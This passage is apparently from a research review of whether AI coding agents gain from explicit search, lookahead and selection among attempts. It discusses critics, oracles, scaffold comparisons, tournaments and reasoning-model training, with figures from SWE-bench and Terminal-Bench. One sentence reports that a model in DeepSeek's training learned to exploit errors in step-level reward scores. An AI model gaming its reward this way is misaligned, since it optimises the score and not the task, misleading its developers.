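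A critic's value can depend heavily on how much text it can read. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) used a critic to select among 32 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, which solved 67.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt. Selection with this critic raised the score to 74.6%, while selection with an older critic from the SWE-Gym project lowered it to 65.4%. In a separate test of the SWE-RM critic, a context window of 32,000 tokens (word pieces) was long enough for only 12.5% of the attempts, and selection reached 67.4%, a negligible gain over one attempt. With 256,000 tokens, the critic could score every attempt, and selection reached 74.4%.

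Partial attempts are much harder to judge, and they matter more for lookahead. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 147,002 attempts from four combinations of model and scaffold. It measured the probability that a monitor scores a successful attempt above a failed one on the same task, with ties counting half. After 20,000 tokens, 88% of the attempts in the main dataset had run a test and 33% had edited code, but this probability was 0.50 for a fine-tuned neural monitor, no better than chance. The monitors did somewhat better at comparing attempts on different tasks, because their scores tracked task difficulty. A monitor can look accurate in that comparison even if it gives every attempt on a task the same score, which makes it useless for choosing between those attempts.

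The neural monitor had only 0.6 billion parameters, and the critic swaps above suggest that size matters. The comparison was also between attempts with different histories, whereas one-step lookahead compares actions that share one. So the result doesn't show that step-level ranking is impossible.

Other work also finds that the useful evidence arrives late. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), the median coding attempt made its first edit at step 22 and first checked an edit at step 28. Exploration before that point predicted success poorly. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports a similar pattern for long tasks in general. At the halfway point, no measure of an agent's uncertainty averaged above 0.60 at separating successes from failures across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, where 0.5 is chance. The best measure, the agent's stated confidence, reached 0.85 only once the attempt was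 complete. A critic that judges finished patches well is therefore still likely to rank actions poorly when a search must choose before there is an edit to examine.

### Replacing the ranker with an oracle

One can test the poor-ranker explanation directly by replacing the learned ranker with an oracle that always picks the candidate most likely to lead to success. The agent, the tasks and the number of candidates stay fixed. In the toy model, the oracle sets $q = 1$, and the search gain becomes $p(1-p)D$.

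Four of the cases in the toy model have the same gain of 1.2 points with an ordinary ranker. With an oracle, the gain rises to 12 points in the case with the poor ranker, but only to 1.5 for the agents that are reliably right or reliably wrong, and to 1.4 for the agent facing an unimportant choice. If the gain stays small with an oracle, then poor value estimates are not the cause. Either the candidates are nearly all good, they are nearly all bad, or the choice between them hardly matters.

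An experimenter can easily build an oracle for finished attempts by running the hidden tests and counting a task as solved if any attempt passes. In experiments by Zainullina and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 22% of tasks with one attempt, 34% when the critic chose among five attempts, and 46% when an oracle chose. The critic captured half of the available gain, so a better ranker would clearly have helped that agent.

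Newer agents may have less to gain from choosing between attempts. Srinivasan and colleagues found that attempts on the same task usually have the same outcome, with an intraclass correlation (the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between tasks) of 0.71 to 0.82. If one attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, a perfect choice between two attempts raises the success rate by $p(1-p)$. With an overall success rate of 50%, the average gain over tasks is 0.25 times the share of variation within tasks, or about 5 to 7 percentage points. The gain would be 25 points if attempts on the same task were no more alike than attempts on different tasks.

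This version of the test still concerns whole attempts. It measures how much an agent's results vary, and most of that variation might come from late mistakes unrelated to foresight. Testing lookahead requires an oracle that values single actions. To build one, the experimenter would take each candidate action, let the agent finish the task from there many times, and use the success rate as the action's value. This requires restoring the same state repeatedly, so it would only work on tasks whose state can be reliably saved or replayed.

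The number of continuations needed depends on the size of the effect. With success rates near one half and $M$ continuations per action, the standard error of the difference between two actions is about $0.71/\sqrt{M}$. A difference of 0.5 is twice its standard error with eight continuations per action, but a difference of 0.06 needs about 560. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) replayed parts of 499 attempts at finding the files relevant to an issue, and the effects of single steps were too weak to locate with a feasible number of replays. That fits a forgiving task with small $D$, but it could also mean that the few important steps are hard to find among many unimportant ones.

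Sampling too few continuations can also make an oracle look worse than it is. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, tree search with an oracle that judged finished programs perfectly still missed 25 database queries that iterative correction solved. In 12 of these, the search failed to choose the right partial query among several with equal scores. Such ties can happen early in the search, when no completion has succeeded yet and every partial query scores zero.

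An action oracle is also limited to the actions the agent proposes. If the agent misreads the duration bug and all four candidates patch only the duration function, even perfect value estimates won't improve the result. An experimenter can test for this by adding a known good action to the candidates, such as the repair to the helper. If the oracle then picks it and the success rate rises, the agent had failed to propose a better option, and the small gain was not evidence that it had planned well.

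## Scaffolds and repeated attempts with frontier models

The second step of the inference, that explicit search adds little to strong models, is only partly true of recent models. Changing the scaffold around a single attempt often makes no clear difference, but choosing among many finished attempts can add more than ten percentage points. Neither result is much evidence for or against lookahead.

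### A loop, a search and two commercial scaffolds

METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need to complete tasks on which the model succeeds 50% of the time. METR mostly uses two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a reactive loop. Triframe searches before every action. An adviser suggests a strategy, several copies of the model propose actions in parallel, several more rate the proposals, and the scaffold executes only the highest-rated one.

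In February 2026, METR compared these scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. It used a bootstrap, resampling the results at random many times and recomputing both time horizons each time. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% of them. Neither difference was statistically significant. The percentages show how often one scaffold came out ahead but not by how much, so they don't rule out a moderate effect hidden by noise.

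Neither comparison isolates search. Claude Code's main agent is a simple loop, like ReAct, although it can start subagents to look through code or plan next steps. Its prompts are also much longer and include instructions to keep to-do lists. Codex uses a loop and Triframe uses search, but they also differ in their prompts and file-editing tools, and OpenAI optimised Codex for its own models. If comparing these two gives any evidence about search, it slightly favours search.

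Comparing Triframe with ReAct on the same model would better isolate the effect of search. This comparison appears only in a footnote, which reports preliminary results without figures. GPT-5 did better with Triframe, and Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct. The Opus result is a problem for the inference to internal planning, because internal planning should make search redundant, not harmful. In the toy model, search hurts only if the ranker is worse than chance. But the toy model assumes that search leaves the agent's proposals unchanged, whereas Triframe shows the model an adviser's text before every action, which could lower $p$.

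Opus 4.5 also made mistakes in Claude Code that a little foresight would have prevented. One task limited the number of queries to a function. In several runs, the agent used most of its queries in an automated script that didn't print the results, so it learned nothing from them. In another run, it wrote a four-step plan, realised at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR does not report how often such mistakes happened in ReAct, but a near-zero difference between scaffolds is compatible with failures to look ahead.

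### One scaffold can help one model and hinder another

The split between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 fits a wider pattern. In 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same model in several scaffolds. On GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require browsing and reading files, switching from a general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one improved some models and made others worse. On a scientific programming benchmark, a scaffold that debugs its own code made every model more accurate and cheaper to run.

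Gundlach and colleagues' data can't separate the contributions of tools, prompts, memory and sampling, so it can't show how much search alone helps. They speculate that a developer can train a model inside its own scaffold and adapt the two to each other. A model trained that way might do badly in an unfamiliar search scaffold, which is another reason its gain from search might be small, whether or not it plans internally.

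The best scaffold also depends on the tasks. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports tests of one Nvidia model in six scaffolds. The model scored highest with Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of software tasks (49.45%), and with Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (61.80%). Testing one search scaffold on one benchmark could therefore give an unrepresentative answer even for a single model.

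Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tried to control for this by running five models in three scaffolds: ReAct, a planner followed by an executor, and a team of planner, actor and rater. He predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. But on the harder questions, Opus 4.7 had the largest gap in the study between its best and worst scaffolds, at 28 points. That figure excludes attempts affected by a software fault; counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points.

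This is weak evidence that Opus 4.7 lacked foresight. ReAct was its worst scaffold on those questions and had a different web tool from the other two. The rater reviewed progress but didn't choose between alternative actions, so none of the scaffolds performed explicit search. Starace also ran the models with reasoning switched off, so a separate planning stage may have replaced planning they would normally do in their chain of thought.

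### Voting among sixteen attempts

Repeated attempts produce much clearer gains. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran each of five models sixteen times on every task. The model then summarised the main hypotheses, decisions, progress and failures of each attempt. A four-round knockout tournament used these summaries to select one of the sixteen attempts. In each pairing, the model voted eight times on which attempt was better, without access to the hidden tests.

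The full procedure adds a refinement stage. It stops the first tournament when four attempts remain and gives their summaries to sixteen new attempts, each started in a fresh environment. A second tournament picks the final answer from the new attempts. The table shows the average success rates of the first and refined attempts, and the success rate of the final answer.

| Model | Verified: first (%) | Verified: refined (%) | Verified: final (%) | Terminal: first (%) | Terminal: refined (%) | Terminal: final (%) |
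|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 70.9 | 76.0 | 77.6 | 46.9 | 52.5 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3 | 76.2 | 76.6 | 52.5 | 56.9 | 64.8 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 67.4 | 74.0 | 75.6 | 40.6 | 50.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.8 | 74.3 | 76.0 | 37.9 | 43.7 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.4 | 67.7 | 69.8 | 31.3 | 35.3 | 38.6 |

"Verified" is SWE-bench Verified and "Terminal" is Terminal-Bench 2.0. Opus 4.5 gained 6.7 points on the first and 12.1 on the second.

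Voting without refinement added 5 to 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 8 to 12 on Terminal-Bench on average. It raised Sonnet 4.5 from 67.4% to 73.6% on SWE-bench Verified, about three quarters of its total gain there, and from 40.6% to 54.6% on Terminal-Bench, 86% of its total gain. For Opus 4.5, just narrowing the first sixteen attempts to four raised their average success rate to 75.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 54.3% on Terminal-Bench.

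On SWE-bench Verified, the two models with the lowest starting scores gained the most and the one with the highest score gained the least, as the inference would predict. But on Terminal-Bench, the weakest model gained the least, so a trend on one benchmark is poor evidence that models need less help as they improve.

A small gain can come from poor ranking, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show. The second tournament raised its success rate on SWE-bench Verified by only 0.4 points. When a pairing contained one success and one failure, the model picked the success 48.3% of the time, slightly worse than chance. On Terminal-Bench, it picked the success in 76.7% of such pairings, and the tournament raised its success rate by 7.9 points. Selection could also help on more Terminal-Bench tasks, because 26% of them had both successes and failures among the refined attempts, compared with 12% on SWE-bench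 Verified. Kim and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench attempts are easier to judge because their command output often shows directly whether they worked.

### Why selection does not measure missing lookahead

Unlike stepwise search, selection among attempts judges results that already exist. It exploits variance between attempts, together with hindsight about which one went well.

In the duration example, an agent might always foresee the problem with intervals and decide to repair the helper, but make a typing error in half of its attempts. Choosing perfectly between two independent attempts would raise its success rate from 50% to 75%. A second agent that never considers intervals and always adds the special case would gain nothing, because all its attempts fail in the same way. In this case the agent with foresight gains more from selection, so inferring foresight from a small gain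 would identify the agent that lacks it.

Opus 4.5 solved 427 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified at least once in its first sixteen attempts, but only 209 of them every time. Selecting among attempts can improve results only on the 218 tasks it solved some of the time. Some of the failures on those tasks may have come from a bad early decision that better lookahead would have avoided, and others from a late mistake, but the voting results don't show which. If poor foresight made Opus fail a task in every attempt, that task would be among the 73 it never solved, along with tasks that were too hard for other reasons or had faulty tests.

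Refinement uses hindsight too, since the new attempts start with a record of what earlier ones discovered. Opus 4.5 needed an average of 14 steps after refinement, down from 41, presumably because it no longer had to explore the code. New attempts succeeded 99.2% of the time when all four summaries came from successful attempts, but only 0.1% of the time when none did. Task difficulty explains part of this difference, but refinement solved only one of the 73 SWE-bench Verified tasks that all sixteen first attempts had failed. On Terminal-Bench, it solved five of 26 such tasks. There was no control group of sixteen more attempts from scratch, so even these successes could be luck.

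Refinement also increased the number of tasks that Opus 4.5 failed in every attempt, from 73 to 94, because the first tournament sometimes discarded the successful attempts and passed on mostly failures. A search that predicted consequences could make the same kind of mistake, but here the error was in judging attempts that were already finished.

The gain from more attempts also depends on how long each one runs. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures this gain on the Elo scale, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. If ten attempts compete against one from the same agent, and each is equally likely to be the best, the odds are 10 to 1 that the best is among the ten. Sampling independently and always picking the best attempt therefore gains 400 points for each tenfold increase in budget. In tests of four agent systems with budgets of up to 100 million tokens,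 continuing a session beat this rate only up to a point, after which starting fresh sessions used tokens better. Whether an agent appears to need repeated attempts therefore depends on the budget of the single attempt used as the baseline.

A single selection result can mislead. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that a tournament among three attempts by a newer model added 1.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 2.4 on SWE-bench Pro and 1.9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. These gains are much smaller than those of Kim and colleagues, but three attempts give selection less variance to exploit than sixteen, and the models and rankers also differ.

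### Stepwise search with the same model

Mao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EGSS*, provide a more relevant test, because they compared stepwise search with independent attempts while holding the model and the final selector fixed. Their search branches only where the agent seems unsure which tool to use. It measures this uncertainty as entropy,

$$H = -\sum_a P(a)\log P(a),$$

where $P(a)$ is the probability that the agent chooses tool $a$. Entropy is near zero when one tool is almost certain and high when several are about equally likely. At roughly the most uncertain quarter of steps, the scaffold samples four candidate actions, and a small trained judge scores them. The search keeps the partial attempts with the best total scores and continues from there.

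A second stage chooses among the finished patches. An agent combines the tests written during all the attempts into one test suite. The scaffold discards patches that fail too many of these tests, and three models vote on the rest. Combining the tests helps because tests from one attempt can expose an error that another attempt's own tests missed. Kimi K2, one of the open-weights models in the experiment, tested its own work in 440 attempts, and 157 still ended with a wrong patch.

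With eight candidates, the complete method added 9.0 points to Kimi K2's starting score of 63.2% on SWE-bench Verified. It added 8.8 points for GLM-4.6, another open-weights model, which started at 65.8%. Independent attempts without the stepwise search achieved about half of each gain, as the following comparison shows. Both columns of success rates use the same procedure to choose the final patch.

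| Model | Candidates | Independent attempts (%) | Stepwise search (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 4 | 66.6 | 68.4 | 1.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 6 | 67.6 | 70.6 | 3.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 8 | 67.6 | 72.2 | 4.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 4 | 66.4 | 73.8 | 7.4 |
| GLM-4.6 | 6 | 68.6 | 72.0 | 3.4 |
| GLM-4.6 | 8 | 70.4 | 74.6 | 4.2 |

The difference is positive in all six rows and averages about 4 points. Its exact size is uncertain because the paper gives no error bars for these figures and reports the same 70.6% for Kimi K2 with four candidates in its main results and with six in this comparison. Extra computation in the search stage probably doesn't explain the difference, since Mao and colleagues report that stepwise search used 28% fewer tokens on average than the same number of independent attempts.

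Better coverage explains much of the improvement. With eight candidates, stepwise search produced at least one correct patch for 78.8% of tasks with Kimi K2 and 79.6% with GLM-4.6, compared with 74.2% and 76.6% for independent sampling. The judge may have steered the agent towards better actions, or branching at uncertain steps may have produced more varied patches. To separate these explanations, one could replace the judge with a random choice at the same steps, or measure the success rate of a single attempt that always follows the judge's preferred action.

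Even if the judge is responsible for the gain, it is not clear that it looks ahead. Its scoring guide covers whether a step is consistent with earlier ones, uses the context, puts the right goals first, uses suitable tools and diagnoses the problem precisely. The search adds these scores to the model's log-probabilities for the actions taken so far. This is close to beam search, which ranks partial solutions by the steps already in them. The guide also rewards attention to edge cases and all relevant code paths, so the judge might well prefer repairing the shared helper to adding a special case. But it could do so by recognising good practice, without predicting that the interval test would otherwise fail.

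## Reasoning models that search in their chain of thought

One possible reason search adds little to a strong agent is that the agent already plans in writing. This is a serious possibility for reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before they answer.

### How a reward for the final answer can teach search

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes in detail how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained such a model. The company first built R1-Zero using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the output followed a set format, but not on what the reasoning contained.

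For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the training procedure compared their rewards within the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and $A_i$ is its advantage. Suppose all 16 answers follow the format and four are correct. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the four correct texts more likely and the other twelve less likely.

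A chain of thought that reaches the right answer may include a mistake, a check that finds it and a return to an earlier step. The reward applies to the whole text, so training reinforces the check and the return too. If texts with such checks reach the right answer more often, checking becomes more common, even though nobody has labelled it as good.

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers became much longer, and it increasingly checked earlier steps and explored alternative solutions. At one point in training, its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

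Training may have amplified patterns the model already had. The pretraining data for DeepSeek's base model included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. As a check, Guo and colleagues applied similar training to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. This kind of improvement therefore doesn't require exposure to the output of reasoning models, but human-written solutions could still have supplied some of the patterns.

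### What happened to tree search

DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search. The model divided its answers into marked steps, and a value model guided the search through them. DeepSeek then trained both models on the resulting questions and answers, and repeated the process.

Guo and colleagues describe two obstacles. Text has far more possible continuations than chess has moves, so they capped the number of extensions at each node, but the search could then get stuck on a mediocre solution. The value model was also hard to train, which made it difficult for the system to keep improving. They had related problems with step-level reward models, which score each reasoning step rather than the final answer. It was hard to define a step or judge whether it was correct, and the model being trained learned to exploit errors in the scores.

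These failures occurred when search and step scores were used in large-scale training, so they don't show that explicit search is redundant for a model that reasons well. Guo and colleagues accept that both can help when a finished model answers questions. The poor-ranker explanation also applies to the difficulty with the value model, even though the developers had strong reasons to want a good ranker.

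Moonshot AI took a similar approach with Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model it introduced in the same month. The company relied on longer contexts and better methods for updating the model, without tree search, value functions or step-level reward models. A longer context can substitute for a larger search tree because the model can write an attempt, criticize it and try again in one text, and read all of it before continuing.

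*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) analyses when this substitute should work. In its mathematical model, a reflection after each failed attempt marks one step as mistaken, which lowers that step's relative probability in later attempts by a factor of $e^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ measures how strongly the reasoning model responds to the mark. If reflection often finds the earliest mistake, everything that would have followed from it also becomes less likely. The number of attempts needed then grows only polynomially with the length of the solution, whereas independent sampling can need exponentially many.

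The result is very different if reflection finds only late mistakes. Suppose a solution has $n$ steps, wrong paths keep branching, and reflection always marks a step in the second half until none are left. The chance of a correct first step then does not improve during the first $2^{n/2}$ attempts, or 1,024 for a 20-step solution. In the duration bug, a model has this problem if it keeps refining the special case. If it instead writes "the special case is the wrong approach", it rules out every version of it. Wolf and colleagues tested some of their predictions on mathematics and synthetic reasoning, but not on coding agents. Coding agents may often struggle to find early mistakes by reasoning alone, because the evidence may be in code they haven't read or tests they haven't run.

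### Search traces as training data

In DeepSeek's experiments, search-like text appeared as a by-product of training for correct answers. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) taught it directly, which allows a more controlled comparison. Their task was Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 41, a player might start with 8 × 3 = 24, find no way to reach 41 from there, go back, and solve it with 8 × 5 = 40, 3 − 2 = 1 and 40 + 1 = 41.

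"Stream of Search" trained small language models on Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The study used 12 simple search programs to generate 500,000 searches, recorded as text that included the dead ends and returns. Only about 57% of these searches reached the target. One model was trained on the searches, and an identical model was trained on 500,000 optimal solutions to the same problems. On new sets of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% of problems and the other solved 25.73%, even though the first had seen far fewer correct solutions. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the models trained on searches also solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems.

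The model had to keep track of the game without a scaffold and calculate the result of each move in its text, whereas the search programs could look the result up. The model still made only about two arithmetic errors per search. This is good evidence that a model can carry out a working search within a single text, including simulating the result of each move. Code is harder to simulate this way because the result of an edit depends on files and programs outside the text.

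Written search also needs some computation that isn't written down. Gandhi and colleagues put states, backtracking and goal checks in the text but left out the scores that guided the search programs and the decisions to discard a branch. The model therefore had to choose branches without a written estimate of their value. It may have judged in its activations how promising each branch was, or followed simple habits learned from the traces. So a search could happen partly in the text and partly in the activations. A follow-up, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), uses failed searches as context for each step of an optimal solution, so that the model learns good steps for the situations where its own search would need them.

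### Written planning in a coding task

In the duration example, a coding agent's chain of thought might read:

> A special case for "1h30" in the duration function would fix the reported example, but intervals would still be wrong because the interval function calls the same helper. Changing the helper fixes both, but another caller might rely on a bare number meaning minutes. I'll search for callers before changing it.

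In this text, the agent compares two edits, predicts results it hasn't observed, and uses those predictions to choose between the edits. It also plans a search to deal with a risk of the edit it prefers.

Much of what agents write falls short of this. When an agent writes "Next I'll open the helper and change the way it splits the text", it is narrating a step without considering alternatives, which is closer to the greedy, step-by-step reasoning described earlier. "The interval test failed, so the special case wasn't enough" is reactive correction, because it responds to a result the agent has already seen. Both can appear in long, careful-looking reasoning, so length is a poor measure of planning.

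### Counting alternatives in coding agents' reasoning

*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) cites about ten studies of the records of coding agents' thoughts and actions, on subjects such as how successful and failed attempts differ and why agents fail after reaching the right code. Counts of the alternatives an agent considers are more relevant here.

Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, made these counts for 2,801 attempts by seven open-weights models on small coding tasks. A language model read each chain of thought without being told which prompt had produced it, and had to quote evidence for what it counted. Some prompts asked the agent to develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best. These prompts added about 3.5 candidate strategies per attempt, and the agents worked out and then discarded about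 three of them.

The agents compared strategies mostly in text. Attempts that discarded one strategy cost about 1.9 times as much as attempts that discarded none, but the median number of tool calls rose only from 7 to 8. Coding agents can therefore consider several strategies without any search in the scaffold.

Weinberger and Hozez found no credible benefit from the branching prompt. Agents succeeded on 96.5% of tasks with the ordinary prompt and 95.2% with the branching prompt. An apparent gain of 4.8 points on the harder tasks shrank to 0.4 when they checked it on attempts they hadn't used to decide which tasks were hard. They also found no case where a discarded strategy contained a solution that an ordinary attempt had looked for and missed.

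As with explicit search, the agents may already have chosen well, or the choice may hardly have mattered. The tasks involved fewer than four files, almost none depended on a choice of architecture, and the success rate was so high that the experiment could detect only differences of about 2.8 points or more. Counting candidates also doesn't show whether the agent rejected them because of the consequences it predicted.

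The labels were also imperfect. When a different model repeated the labelling, overall agreement was low (a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although it was between 0.55 and 0.68 for the most important categories, including discarded strategies. Prompts that asked for deep thinking produced 2.2 times as much reasoning but no median increase in hypotheses, evidence gathering or verification, which also supports the warning about length.

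### When more reasoning adds little

If written planning can replace a search scaffold, reasoning should improve performance on tasks where planning helps. The evidence from software tasks is mixed. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. But on SWE-bench Verified, R1-Zero scored 43.2% and V3 scored 42.0%. The final R1 model reached 49.2%, but its training also included code engineering data, so the whole difference can't be attributed to reasoning.

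Guo and colleagues explain the modest result by saying that software tasks take a long time to grade, so they did little reinforcement learning on them. The result dates from early 2025 and may not hold for newer models with more training on software, but it shows that a model can learn to search productively in mathematical text without getting much better at repairing software.

Practitioners' reports also conflict. Some report that reasoning helps OpenAI's models on agentic software tasks but not Anthropic's, while others find that asking Claude Code to think harder makes a difference. In a separate SWE-bench experiment with 150 combinations of model, task and effort level, Weinberger and Hozez found that more effort raised success for some models and tasks but only raised cost for others. With Claude Sonnet 5 on five easier tasks, a controller that reduced reasoning effort cut costs by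 about 75%. All 15 attempts succeeded, as did every attempt at the default effort, so these tasks can't show how much reasoning helps on harder ones.

### Whether the text drives the choice

A chain of thought can mislead because the model may settle on an edit in its activations and then write a comparison that merely justifies it, or may foresee a problem there and never write it down. Weinberger and Hozez accept earlier findings that visible reasoning leaves out some of the computation, and limit their claims to what the text contains. They couldn't count anything for Claude Sonnet 5 because its reasoning text wasn't available.

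They did find that assumptions unsupported by the code were associated with lower success (correlation −0.19). This suggests that the reasoning's content is related to the result, but harder tasks could produce both the assumptions and the failures. A better test would change the text and observe the next action. An experimenter could replace the prediction that intervals would stay wrong with a false statement that intervals use separate code. If the agent then switched to the special case, the written prediction was guiding its choice. If it still repaired the helper, something else was probably responsible.

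### The two-by-two test

A more direct test of the explanation is to run the same agent on the same tasks with reasoning on or off and explicit search on or off. If written planning has replaced the scaffold's search, the gain from search should be small with reasoning on and larger with it off. The toy model gives the following predictions when the ranker and tasks stay the same.

| Reason for the small gain | Gain with reasoning (points) | Gain without reasoning (points) |
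|---|---|---|
| Reasoning improves the choice of action | 1.2 | 9.6 |
| Internal planning or habit improves the choice | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| The ranker is poor | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| The task is forgiving | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Reasoning helps the agent repair bad choices | 1.2 | 9.6 |

In the first row, turning reasoning off lowers $p$ from 0.97 to 0.6. In the last row, turning reasoning off leaves $p$ at 0.6 but raises $D$ from 0.06 to 0.5 because the agent repairs fewer mistakes.

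If the gain from search returns with reasoning off, it would show that the ranker works and that the tasks reward better choices, so a bad ranker or unsuitable tasks couldn't explain the small gain with reasoning on. It wouldn't show whether the written reasoning helps with planning or with review. To test that, the experimenter could allow reasoning only before the first edit in one condition and only after test results in another. If the gain stays small, three explanations would remain possible, including internal planning.

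With reasoning turned off, an agent might still write its plan in code comments, a to-do list or the messages between its actions, so the scaffold would have to prevent this. Reasoning should stay on for the ranker in all four conditions, because otherwise $q$ would change along with $p$.

No published experiment appears to have run all four conditions on coding agents. Starace turned reasoning off, but his scaffolds didn't perform explicit search. The nearest comparison is in mathematics, where Guo and colleagues report results for one answer and for a majority vote, mostly among 64 answers. The models with "Distill" in their names are smaller models trained on 800,000 examples generated with R1, so they also write long reasoning, unlike GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

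| Model | One answer (%) | Majority vote (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 26.7 | 10.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 52.7 | 23.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4 | 80.0 | 29.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 83.3 | 27.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 80.0 | 10.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 86.7 | 16.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 83.3 | 10.7 |
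| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 86.7 | 6.9 |

These scores are for AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so small differences mean little. Several reasoning models gained more than 20 points from voting, and GPT-4o, one of the two models without long reasoning, gained the least. If written search simply replaced repeated sampling, those two models should have gained the most. The gains are largest for models that are right about half the time and smaller for models that are right much more or less often, similar to the factor $p(1-p)$ in the toy model. A model's success rate with one answer seems to explain its gain better than whether it uses long reasoning.

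The models differ in many other ways, and voting among finished answers isn't lookahead, so this comparison can't replace the two-by-two test. But it does show how that test could mislead. If a coding agent fails nearly every task with reasoning off, as GPT-4o did here, the search gain will stay small even if written planning explains the agent's success with reasoning on. The tasks therefore need to be easy enough that the agent solves a fair share with reasoning off, but hard enough that it still fails some with reasoning on.

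## How much foresight SWE-bench tasks require

Most of the search experiments described so far used SWE-bench or one of its subsets. A small search gain on these tasks is weak evidence about the agent if $D$, the toy model's measure of how much a choice matters, is small. $D$ might be small because most of the fixes need little foresight, or because an agent that can run tests and undo its edits can correct mistakes it didn't foresee.

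### What a task contains

Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a bug report or feature request that the maintainers of a Python library have since resolved. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and submits a patch. As Brand and Denain (2025) explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, the patch must pass every test in two hidden sets. The tests in the first set failed on the old code and pass once the issue is resolved. Those in the second set passed on the old code and check that the patch hasn't broken anything. In the duration example, the first set would include "1h30" and the interval, and the second would include formats the library already read correctly.

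Most SWE-bench fixes are small. Annotators estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the code would need for each. They put 39% of the tasks at under 15 minutes, 52% at 15 minutes to an hour, 8% at one to four hours, and only three tasks above that. The maintainers' patches changed an average of 5 lines in the first group, 14 in the second and 50 in the third. The time estimates are rough and may be too low. When METR had engineers fix four of the tasks in the shortest group, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

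A short patch can still require foresight. Repairing the shared helper might take only two lines, but an agent would need to know about intervals to choose that repair over the special case. In a five-line fix, though, few edits can constrain later ones, so long chains of dependent decisions are probably rare.

### A fixed pipeline and a minimal loop

*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) suggests that many of these tasks can be solved without choosing actions with later ones in mind. It describes a program in which a language model follows a fixed series of steps instead of choosing its actions. The model narrows the code down from files to functions to specific lines, writes patches for those lines, and writes tests that help to select a patch. With GPT-4o, the program solved 96 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite (32.0%) at \$0.70 per task. SWE-agent, which let the same model choose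 its own actions, solved 18.3% at \$2.53 per task.

The pipeline does include explicit search. It generates 40 patches per task, keeps those that break the fewest existing tests, filters them with a test that reproduces the bug, and submits the most common one. This search only selects among finished patches, so it involves no lookahead, but it may account for much of the lead over SWE-agent. The model could also have planned while writing a patch. The result shows that a third of these tasks didn't require a model to plan a sequence of actions. The share may be larger for better models. According to Brand and Denain, DeepSeek reported 57.6% on SWE-bench Verified for a 2025 version of R1 in the same pipeline.

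The opposite approach is to let the model make every decision and give it almost no help. The SWE-bench team built mini-SWE-agent to compare models this way, using a reactive loop in which the model's only tool is a command line. In December 2025, the best model in this loop, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 74.4% of SWE-bench Verified. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, all in mini-SWE-agent. The earlier GPT-5 had scored 69.0%.

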